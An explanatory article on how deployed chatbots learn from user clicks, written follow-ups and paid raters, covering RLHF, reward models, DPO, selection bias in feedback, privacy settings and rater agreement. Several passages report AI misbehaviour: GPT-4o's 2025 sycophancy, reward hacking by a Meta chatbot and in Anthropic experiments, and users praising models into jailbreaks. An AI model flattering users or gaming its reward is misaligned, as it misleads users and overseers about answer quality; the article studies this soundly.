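# How deployed AI systems learn from user feedback and human raters

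## What a feedback loop after deployment is, and where RLHF fits

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network whose billions of adjustable numbers (its weights) determine how likely it is to produce any given text in reply to a prompt. Developers train the model, release it, and then keep collecting evidence of how people judge its answers. Users supply some of that evidence when they click a thumbs-up, pick one of two answers, rephrase a question or abandon the conversation. Raters, whom developers pay or recruit to judge answers under written guidelines, supply much of the rest. If developers train the next version on these judgments and then collect new judgments of that version, the process is a feedback loop. The best-known way to adjust the weights using these judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

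### Once round the loop

Suppose a user tells a model that a close friend has cancelled on her for the third time, that they have argued about it by text, and that she is wondering whether to end the friendship. The model could give a careful answer that offers sympathy, mentions that three cancellations can have several explanations, and suggests a phone call before she decides anything. Or it could give a partisan answer, saying that she is right to be angry and that a real friend would have turned up.

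Say the chatbot shows her the partisan answer and she clicks thumbs-up. Some weeks later a rater sees her message with both answers and prefers the careful one. Both judgments go into a dataset with many thousands of others. The developer trains a separate network, the reward model, to predict such judgments and score any answer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, tests the result and releases it. The next person who has fallen out with a friend gets an answer from the new version and reacts to it.

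The update changes the model's weights as a whole rather than adding a rule about friends, so judgments about quarrels can also change what the model tells someone complaining about a boss or a doctor. Which way the answer moves depends on how heavily the developer counts the user's click relative to the rater's choice.

The same cycle works outside chat. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds of it with an agent that built towers on request. People gave the agent instructions in 55,000 episodes, and annotators judged the episodes. The researchers then fitted a reward model to those judgments, used it to train a new agent, and repeated the process.

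A model in a feedback loop usually doesn't learn while it talks to users. Its weights stay fixed between releases, so if a thousand users corrected the same mistake one afternoon, the model would still be making it that evening. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), which introduced a public chatbot from Meta, used the phrase "continual learning", but a footnote explained that training would happen in large successive batches.

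### Weights, system prompts and memory

Developers can also change a chatbot's behaviour without updating its weights. A system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation. A line in it such as "do not take sides in personal disputes" takes effect everywhere at once and stops working when someone deletes it. Memory affects only one user at a time. The software stores notes about that user, such as "prefers blunt advice", and inserts them into the user's later conversations. This can look like learning to the user, but the underlying model is the same one everybody else gets.

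*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed both the prompt and the weights to address a problem in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, had made it sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their views against sound judgment. The rollout finished on a Friday. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI added that memory had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, so the three mechanisms interact. The rest of this section is mostly about the weights.

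### From preferences to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The first step is supervised fine-tuning. A newly trained language model only continues text, so contractors wrote good answers to prompts and the researchers trained the model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This produces a usable starting policy. A policy is the model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

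The next step is to collect preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label marking which one a person preferred. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses at a time, which is efficient because a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had reported that people compare things much more consistently than they score them, which is a reason to ask for rankings rather than scores out of ten.

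The reward model turns these comparisons into numbers. It gives each response a score r, and it usually relies on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, to connect scores with choices:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the careful answer about the quarrel (A) has a score of 1.2 and the partisan one (B) has a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 in 100 raters will prefer A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) across the pairs. This loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, and the larger loss leads to a larger correction to the scores.

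The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so a single score means nothing by itself. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. One limitation is that each response gets the same score for all raters. A 73% prediction could describe raters who all lean mildly towards the careful answer, or a firm majority who prefer it and a firm minority who don't, and the formula gives the same result in both cases.

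### Reward minus a penalty

Now the policy itself changes. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score: the model generates responses, something scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In RLHF the quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(new policy ‖ old policy)

where x is a prompt and y a response that the new policy writes. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how much likelier the new policy is than the old one to write them. The number β sets the price of moving away.

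In theory, this problem has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses as its starting point. Under the best policy, the probability of each response is its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the old model wrote only our two answers, each half the time. With β = 1, the new model writes the careful answer 73% of the time, exactly the share of raters who prefer it. This rises to 88% with β = 0.5 and over 99.99% with β = 0.1. So the model can almost always give an answer that about a quarter of the raters did not prefer. This is the expected result of maximising a score when the penalty is weak.

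According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty preserves some variety in the responses and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Staying near that text matters because the reward model only predicts human judgment and is fitted to a limited sample. If training pushes hard enough for a high score, the policy will learn responses that raise the score without doing what the designers wanted it to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a blatant case at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a chatbot partly to earn heart reactions from users, and when they pushed this too far, it began ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!"

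Most cases are harder to spot. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) looked for them in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by splitting their comparison data in half and fitting a reward model to each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with both. The scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. This gap suggests that the policy was exploiting quirks of the reward model it was trained against. If anything, the gap understates the problem, since both halves of the data came from the same raters and the two models could share a flaw. Bai and colleagues set the KL coefficient at only 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without it.

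### The policy gradient, and why old data goes stale

How does a score change billions of weights? The standard answer is the policy gradient. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives it at length, and in its simplest form for whole responses it reads:

∇J = average over y from the current policy of [ advantage(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

J is the expected reward, and π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy writes response y to prompt x. ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to adjust the weights to make y more likely. The advantage is how much better y scored than the policy's typical response to the same prompt. Suppose the model writes four answers about the quarrel, and they score 1.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.6, so the advantages are +0.6, −0.4, −0.2 and 0. The update pushes the probability of the first answer up and the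 next two down, and doesn't push the last in either direction.

The average is taken over responses from the current policy, so the method needs on-policy data, meaning responses from the same version of the model that the developer is updating. Responses from last month's model would give the right direction for updating that model, but not necessarily the current one. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, can reuse a batch for several steps. It corrects for changes in the model by weighting each response by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It also clips that ratio, because the correction becomes unreliable once the two versions differ too much.

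Human judgments also become outdated as the model changes. A developer can generate fresh responses in seconds and have the reward model score them, but the reward model learned from judgments of older responses. When Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Pong using only comparisons collected at the start of training, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless volleys. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented such failures. This is the technical case for a feedback loop rather than one big round of labelling, because every update leads the model to produce responses that nobody has judged yet.

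Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The exact solution above gives the best policy for a given reward, so it can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the policy. The reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt and so cancels in any comparison. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat RLHF with PPO. But plain DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, so it has the full staleness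 problem. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) therefore describes an iterated version that gathers new pairs as the model changes.

### Users and raters

This mathematics is the same whether the judgments come from users or raters, but in practice the source matters a good deal.

The user with the quarrel judges the answer to her own question. She has no guidelines and no obligation to be fair to her friend. Unlike a rater, she knows what the friend is like and, a week later, whether the advice worked. But she clicks long before then, probably while still upset. A rater sees only the text. Ouyang and colleagues used a test to select roughly 40 contractors, gave them detailed instructions, and asked them to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted. The researchers acknowledged that the contractors could guess wrong. Raters also don't necessarily check facts. The crowdworkers in the Anthropic study were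 instructed to reward honesty but still often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. These crowdworkers were like users in some ways, since they wrote the conversations they judged and decided for themselves what "helpful" meant.

Raters are expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and expects buyers to throw out much of the early batches. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues priced 5,000 comparisons of video-game clips at about $36, which was five hours at the US minimum wage. A click from a user costs almost nothing, but few users click. Han and colleagues found heart reactions on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. A click on a single answer also doesn't compare it with another, whereas a rater can see the careful and the partisan reply together.

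Users' clicks may also be misleading. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers re-judge messages from BlenderBot 3. The crowdworkers rated 90% of the messages that users had liked as good, compared with 82% of those without any reaction, so a like carried some information. But they also gave a good rating to 53% of the messages that users had flagged as nonsensical. Some of those users may have noticed a problem that an outsider would miss. Others were surely playing around, since roughly 30% of the conversations were adversarial or toxic. We can't separate the two groups using these numbers alone.

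### How the loop came to chatbots

Before the method was applied to language, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it on simulated robots and Atari games. They showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. With 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, they taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a scoring formula. InstructGPT brought the approach to general instructions in 2022. Contractors preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT's prompts came largely from users of earlier versions, while contractors supplied the judgments. The researchers noted that the preference and reinforcement steps could be repeated indefinitely, but they did little of this in practice, and most of their comparisons used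 answers from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning.

Anthropic did run this loop a month later. Over about five weeks, Bai and colleagues trained new reward models and policies roughly once a week and used each new policy to collect more comparisons from crowdworkers. To check that the new data itself helped, they trained two models on equally large datasets, only one of which included comparisons from the later rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on that dataset. Further improvement was getting harder, though. The final reward model predicted the human choice 74% of the time on the earliest data and 67% on the newest, because two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one.

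These participants were still paid, whereas BlenderBot 3x, Meta's successor to BlenderBot 3, learned from members of the public, who left more than 155,000 pieces of feedback in about 353,000 conversations. Xu and colleagues combined that feedback with crowdworkers' labels and used a training method that directly lowers the probability of bad responses, without reinforcement learning. Evaluators judged 94.4% of the new model's responses good, up from 85.3%. This is encouraging evidence that public feedback can improve a model, but only after much paid checking and filtering.

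### What developers have kept and what they have replaced

By 2025 human preference was one reward among several. OpenAI described training ChatGPT on a mix of signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked the answers. The biggest addition is the checkable reward. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run tests on code, so no person has to judge each attempt. Raters struggle to judge long attempts anyway because it is hard to say which step went wrong, as *Training Pipeline*, a set of Calvin University lecture slides, points out. Lambert reports that many developers drop the KL penalty for this kind of training, which makes sense if the penalty is mainly meant to protect a fallible reward model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia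 (2026) contrast a checker that favours wrong answers, which someone has specified badly, with a reward model that favours agreeable answers, which may be reproducing its raters' preferences faithfully.

AI systems now also do much of the writing and some of the judging that people used to do. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, answers from stronger models have largely replaced human ones in supervised fine-tuning. An LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares responses, costs far less than a human rater. Developers can give it a rubric for questions that have no answer key, though someone still has to choose the criteria. For the quarrel, the criteria might include whether the answer considers the friend's side and whether it leaves the decision to the user. In a chapter summary, the publisher Manning gives the rule of thumb that human preference data is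 noisy but not very biased, and AI preference data is the reverse. Unlike bias, noise averages out as the dataset grows, which may be part of why the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. How much human data goes into the latest models, compared with AI judgments, is not public. In 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose makers had released all of their human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it.

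## What users' reactions, messages and behaviour reveal

Users give explicit feedback on purpose, such as by clicking a thumbs-up or choosing between two answers. Developers infer implicit feedback from what users write or do after an answer. Explicit feedback is easier to interpret, but most answers never receive any.

### Clicks and choices

A thumbs-up records a positive rating for one answer, usually along with the conversation that led to it. In *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024), Microsoft named thumbs selections, pooled across users, as data its models could learn from. The woman who fell out with her friend might click thumbs-up because the answer helped or because it took her side. A thumbs-down might mean that the answer was right but unwelcome. Emoji convey more of the user's mood, but they are also ambiguous. A heart, the reaction that Meta used for training,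 could express thanks for the advice or affection for the chatbot.

Ratings are also rare. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) say in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* that 1–3% of users give them, and cite earlier evidence that asking too often makes users less satisfied.

In a side-by-side choice, the software shows two answers and records which one the user prefers, which directly produces a preference pair. The best-known public source is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and rank the answers. Its conversations make up the LMSYS-Chat-1M dataset. Side-by-side choices remove some of the guesswork because the same user judges both answers in the same mood, but they don't show the reason for the preference. The user may have preferred the longer answer, or read one more carefully than the other. Chang and colleagues found that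 people read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one and looked at different parts of it.

Visitors to the Arena also come to test models, which affects what they ask. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared LMSYS with WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations from people who shared their logs in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. They describe the LMSYS conversations as shorter, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, and WildChat as closer to what people really need.

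### What users write next

A written reply can give much more information than a click. If the woman answers "No, I wanted to know what to text her back", she reveals that the answer failed and what would fix it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sort such replies into five categories. The counts below come from LMSYS conversations that one of the three researchers annotated by hand, and the examples are invented.

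| Category | What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Asks for the same thing again | "What I mean is, should I stay friends with her?" | 37 |
| Make aware with correction | Points out an error and how to fix it | "No, she cancelled three times, not once" | 18 |
| Make aware without correction | Only points out an error | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have included | "Do you mean call her today?" | 24 |
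| Positive feedback | Thanks the model or confirms the answer | "Thanks, that helps" | 9 |

These 101 cases came from 77 of the 223 conversations left after removing non-English and offensive ones. Complaints and queries outnumbered thank-yous by about ten to one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues sensibly suggest that this is because users get a better answer by correcting a model but gain nothing by thanking it.

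The same kind of feedback can have different causes. A user may rephrase a question because the model misunderstood her, or because she noticed that her wording was vague. A request for clarification may mean that the answer left something out, but a good answer can also prompt further questions. Even a clear correction may reflect one person's taste. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. That is useful for her next recipe, but a model shouldn't learn from it to make everyone's pasta vegan. The researchers had another model judge whether each piece of written feedback should apply to every user who asked the same question. It judged that only 47.9% should, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of its judgments in a sample.

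Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat's multi-turn conversations, with these results:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Retry with feedback | 26.51% |
| Retry without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

After the fifth turn, retries with feedback made up 83.15% of messages. The average WildChat conversation lasts 2.54 turns, so most users have left by then, some satisfied and some fed up. Those who remain mostly want something they haven't got and think it worth another try, so the high share of retries doesn't show that answers get worse as conversations go on.

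The amount of feedback found also depends on how researchers define it. In Jin and colleagues' figures, retries and praise together make up about 45% of the messages after the first. Liu and colleagues annotated 34 WildChat conversations by hand, using the five categories in the table of examples above, and found feedback in 165 of 179 follow-ups. Their conversations were longer than average, which explains part of the difference, but even among second messages the count was 30 out of 34. They treat "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a sign that the first plot fell short, while Jin and colleagues count a request as new if the user has substantially reformulated it. Both definitions are defensible, but a developer who used the broader one would train on about twice as many messages counted as complaints.

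### Can a program find the feedback?

Nobody can read millions of conversations by hand, so researchers use a language model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the five categories to Mixtral, an open model, and checked its output against their own annotations. Of the 134 passages it flagged, 58 really were feedback, a precision of 43%. Its recall, the share of the real feedback that it found, was 58%. They thought many of the false alarms were debatable, and Mixtral never labelled praise as a complaint. It extracted about 174,000 examples from all of LMSYS, with roughly 15 negative for each positive one.

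Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a better prompt but also a harder test. On excerpts that ended with a known piece of feedback, the model recognised it as feedback with 81% accuracy. On whole conversations, where it had to label every follow-up, accuracy fell to 42% and recall to 36%. Most follow-ups in those conversations contained feedback, so a program that flagged every one would have been more accurate. The model named the exact category with 49% accuracy.

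GPT-4o-mini was a small model even then, and current models surely label feedback better, but a better classifier can't settle cases on which careful readers disagree. Liu and colleagues' own annotators scored 0.70 for agreement on whether a message was feedback and 0.60 on its exact type, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Praise for the wrong thing

Even when a program identifies praise correctly, the praise may be for something the developer doesn't want. Liu and colleagues used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of three samples from each of the two datasets: 1,000 user messages that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to negative feedback and 1,000 chosen at random. The messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic in both datasets. The researchers read these messages and found that users tended to praise the model for going along with improper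 requests. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to "jailbreak" the model, or get round its safety training, and used praise to encourage it to go further.

The toxicity difference is small, and it doesn't mean that most praise is of this kind. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were on average the best written, which suggests that people were often thanking the model for a good answer to a demanding question. Praise is therefore probably better evidence of a good answer in WildChat than in the other dataset. Negative feedback also isn't mostly a response to refusals, which made up under 3% of responses in every group and were about as common before praise as before complaints.

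### Copying, returning and looking

Search engine developers learned a lot from which results people clicked. Chatbots offer few links and users seldom follow them, so chatbot developers look for other kinds of feedback.

Software can record whether a user copied an answer, edited it or, in a code editor, accepted a suggestion. Keeping an output takes more commitment than liking it, so it is stronger evidence that the output was useful, particularly if the user has had time to test it. Copying alone is weaker evidence. A user might copy a one-sided answer to send to a friend, or to show someone else how bad the advice was. Not copying an answer is even weaker evidence that it was bad, because many good answers only need to be read.

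Return visits are a cruder measure. Google keeps information about how often people use its Gemini chatbot until they delete their accounts, according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. People may come back because they found the product useful, but they may also do so out of habit or loneliness, because an employer told them to, or because the last answer didn't solve their problem. The reasons people leave are just as ambiguous. And if someone receives thirty answers on Monday and returns on Thursday, there is no clean way to tell which answer led to the visit.

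Chang and colleagues tracked 59 crowdworkers' mouse positions and used webcams to estimate where they were looking, about ten times a second, while the workers questioned chatbots on topics from Wikipedia. They then tried to predict which of two answers each worker preferred. Reward models that used only the text were right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A model that also used the mouse and eye data was right 64% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 63% without the eye data and to 61% without the mouse data. People tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read further into it.

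Much of the mouse's value seems to come from scrolling. The pointer followed the eyes closely on long answers, because readers had to move it into the text box to scroll, but the two were only weakly related on short ones. Readers can also spend longer on a passage because it is confusing. The participants were paid workers who had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and knew they would have to give a verdict, so the 64% may not apply to someone glancing at a reply on a phone, which has no mouse. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track such movements without consent.

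### The people who don't click

Even if every click were sincere, clicks could give a badly wrong picture because of selection bias: the people who click differ from those who don't. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers and 70% of them satisfy the user. If 0.1% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 0.5% of the dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the chatbot gets 700 thumbs-up and 1,500 thumbs-down, so only about 32% of the clicks are positive.

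| | Answers | Share who click | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 700,000 | 0.1% | 700 |
| Dissatisfied | 300,000 | 0.5% | 1,500 |

Only 700 of the 2,200 clicks, or 32%, are positive. More data doesn't help, since the share would still be 32% with ten times the traffic.

The clicks don't show how much more likely dissatisfied users were to click than satisfied ones, and the estimated share of satisfied users depends on that ratio. If the developer knew the ratio was five, they could multiply the 700 positive clicks by five and compare the resulting 3,500 with the 1,500 negative clicks, which gives an estimate of 70%. A guess of three would give 58%, and a guess of ten would give 82%.

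Gaps this large may occur in real systems. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system whose feedback implied a quality of 34% when the corrected figure was 83%. The 83% is also an estimate, and it depends on the correction method's assumptions.

The standard remedy is reweighting. The developer sorts conversations by topic, then averages the topics' shares of positive clicks, weighting each by the topic's share of all conversations. Suppose that 800,000 of the answers are about programming, 80% of which satisfy the user, and 200,000 are about relationships, 30% of which do. The overall figure is still 70%. Now suppose that people asking about relationships are ten times as likely to click as people asking about programming, but that satisfied and dissatisfied users within each topic are equally likely to click. The raw share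 of positive clicks would be 44%, because relationship conversations are overrepresented among the clicks. Reweighting gives 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%, which is exactly the true figure.

Reweighting by topic mostly fails if dissatisfied users click more within each topic. With the original click rates of 0.1% for satisfied users and 0.5% for dissatisfied ones, 44% of the programming clicks are positive, but only 8% of the relationship clicks are. Reweighting them gives 37% positive, which is slightly better than the unweighted 32% but still far from the true share. Finer topics wouldn't solve this, because dissatisfied users would still click more within each one.

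Morandi and Viswanathan show that click counts alone cannot separate quality from willingness to click, because within a topic many combinations of the two produce exactly the same counts. They tested several correction methods on simulated clicks, using GPT-4's scores as the true quality. Methods without outside information about clicking habits were off by 22 to 33 percentage points, while a version that started from rough assumptions about those habits was off by 4 to 13.

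They argue that an operator can get these assumptions from the feedback channel, by looking at how often thumbs-up arrive and how heavily thumbs-down outnumber them, but that seems too hopeful. In the first illustration, the channel shows about two thumbs-down for each thumbs-up, while the correction depends on knowing that unhappy users are five times as likely to click as happy ones. A much worse chatbot whose happy and unhappy users were equally likely to click could produce the same ratio. To tell these cases apart, the operator needs evidence from people who didn't click, which it could get by surveying a random sample of users. Having raters judge a random sample of conversations would also help, though raters and users may want different things.

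Weighting also cannot change what a click measures. If users like being flattered, perfectly weighted clicks will accurately show how many users liked the flattery, but not whether the response was good.

### What users have agreed to

Company policy and the user's settings determine whether any of this is used for training. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, some without offering an opt-out, and four appeared to include children's chats.

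Most of the companies' current pages describe a setting that lets users control whether their chats are used for training. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, and opting out covers only new conversations, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google trains on Gemini chats while the "Keep activity" setting is on. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic trains on consumer chats if the user allows it, and also on chats flagged for safety review, to improve the detection of misuse. All three offer a temporary or incognito mode whose chats they don't ordinarily use to improve their models.

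Rating a response can override a user's choice to opt out. OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around a thumbs-up or thumbs-down even if the user has opted out. When a Gemini user with "Keep activity" off submits feedback, she also sends Google the last 24 hours of her chats, including uploaded files, and Google may keep what it reviews for up to three years. Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it, after separating it from the user's ID. So a woman who means to rate one sentence of advice may also be sharing everything she pasted in, including her friend's messages. This also adds to the selection problem, because users who have opted out contribute training data mainly through the few conversations they rate.

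Microsoft states in its Copilot FAQ that it trains on consumers' text and voice conversations unless they opt out, and that it excludes signed-in users under 18 and everyone in several countries, including Brazil and South Korea. According to the FAQ, opting out covers past and future conversations, but Microsoft mentions only future ones on a separate page about privacy controls. Users can't opt out of human review. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, changed the default for individual Copilot plans after 24 April 2026. GitHub can now train on these users' prompts and code unless they opt out, as Windows Report described in *GitHub Copilot Will Learn From Your Prompts and Code*. The data it collects can include how they interact with suggestions.

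Meta lists people's interactions with its AI features among its training data. People in the EU can object through a form at any time, and the company promised in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) to honour both new objections and those it had already received. Meta doesn't train on private messages between friends unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI, so any participant can put the others' words into the training data.

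Business customers get different terms. OpenAI doesn't train on their data by default, though they can choose to share it. Anthropic may train on conversations that business users rate, and it keeps those ratings for up to five years too, according to *Is my data used for training?*, its page on commercial products.

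## How trained raters judge subjective answers, and how disagreement is handled

Trained raters can fill some of the gaps in user feedback by judging conversations that no user rated. But two raters who follow the same guidelines may disagree about what to tell a woman whose friend keeps cancelling plans. The developer can treat their disagreement as noise, take a vote or keep both views. Standard training on pooled preference pairs also resolves the disagreement, usually in a way that nobody deliberately chose.

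### Setting up the task

Developers first select conversations for raters to judge. A random sample represents ordinary use but contains few dangerous cases, so developers often add more. They must then give those cases less weight when estimating the model's average quality.

Preference pairs also require different answers to the same prompt. Developers usually get them by running a model several times, but the answers can be nearly interchangeable. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, a devout rater can't record a preference for a religious one.

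Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models on everyday prompts, and their results suggest that this happens often. On average, only 15% of four-answer sets included an answer with traditional values, and 30% included one with "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security. Asking a model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Training models towards particular values barely worked with ordinary sets of answers, but with the varied sets, the fine-tuned models beat the originals in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers for training and judged the comparisons, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from varied answers, not what people thought of the result.

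Raters then receive guidelines, which for the quarrel might explain whether warmth makes up for one-sided advice, or whether a longer answer deserves credit for being thorough. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave raters definitions of five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) left "good" undefined because they wanted to find out what different people meant by it.

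The developer must also choose how raters record a judgment. Comparing two answers is easy, but unlike a rating scale, it doesn't show how large a difference the rater saw. Kirk and colleagues used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to the rater. They point out that ratings can be converted to rankings but not the other way round. However, people use scales differently, so one person's 60 may be another's 80. A rubric makes it easier to see which criteria raters disagree about. In medicine, physicians often write the rubric.

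Comparisons can also fail to show which prompts people care about. Suppose Ann and Ben agree that one model gives better relationship advice and another gives better recipes, but Ann mostly wants advice and Ben mostly wants recipes. Their comparisons would be identical on every prompt, although they should choose different models. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) uses a case like this to prove that no method can always find the best model from comparisons alone. Ratings help only if they also show how much each prompt matters to the person.

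Raters usually practise and take a test before they start. Zhang and colleagues hired raters through a labelling platform for $28–90 an hour, depending on country and education. They trained the raters, tested their attention and had people audit their written explanations. Developers also commonly mix in items with known answers and give some items to several raters. Known answers are a good way to catch raters who aren't reading, but they can do harm on subjective items, because a developer who removes everyone who disagrees with the official answer will end up with raters who agree with each other and with the developer.

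### How much agreement is more than luck?

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 answers, each marks 20 as harmful, and they agree on 80. That 80% agreement overstates how well they agree on which answers are harmful, because most of it comes from answers that are obviously fine.

| | Second rater: harmful | Second rater: fine |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: harmful | 10 | 10 |
| First rater: fine | 10 | 70 |

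Cohen's kappa is a statistic that adjusts for agreement by chance. If the raters had assigned their labels at random, both would mark an answer harmful with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and both would mark it fine with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They would therefore agree 68% of the time. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

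A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low figure makes sense, since the raters agreed on only 10 of the 30 answers that at least one thought harmful. If each had marked half the answers harmful, 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. Comparing kappas from datasets with very different shares of harmful answers is therefore risky.

Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that can handle more than two raters, missing ratings and ordered scales. Ali and colleagues calculated it for toxicity ratings within groups of people who shared a gender, ethnicity or political leaning, and got values between 0.33 and 0.44. Low scores are normal for subjective ratings. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of 0.27 for a well-known dataset of emotions in text and 0.46 for HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset.

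### Error, ambiguity or values

A low agreement score doesn't show why raters disagreed. For example, three raters might give different answers when asked whether a post that calls a religion "a joke" is hate speech, offensive or normal. One may have clicked the wrong button. Another may be unable to tell whether the writer belongs to the religion and is teasing fellow believers. Or all three may understand the post but disagree about when an offensive post becomes hate speech.

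The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. Better training or additional raters can reduce errors, and more context can help with an ambiguous post. But if raters disagree because they have different values, adding raters only gives a more precise estimate of how opinions are split. Showing raters the same item again some weeks later is one way to distinguish careless mistakes from firm views, because raters will probably repeat only the firm views.

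HateXplain has three labels for each of its 20,148 posts. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that raters disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in HateXplain's training set. In the test set, 405 of the 950 disputed posts had only "hate speech" and "offensive" labels, so the raters agreed that these posts were at least offensive but disagreed about whether they were hate speech.

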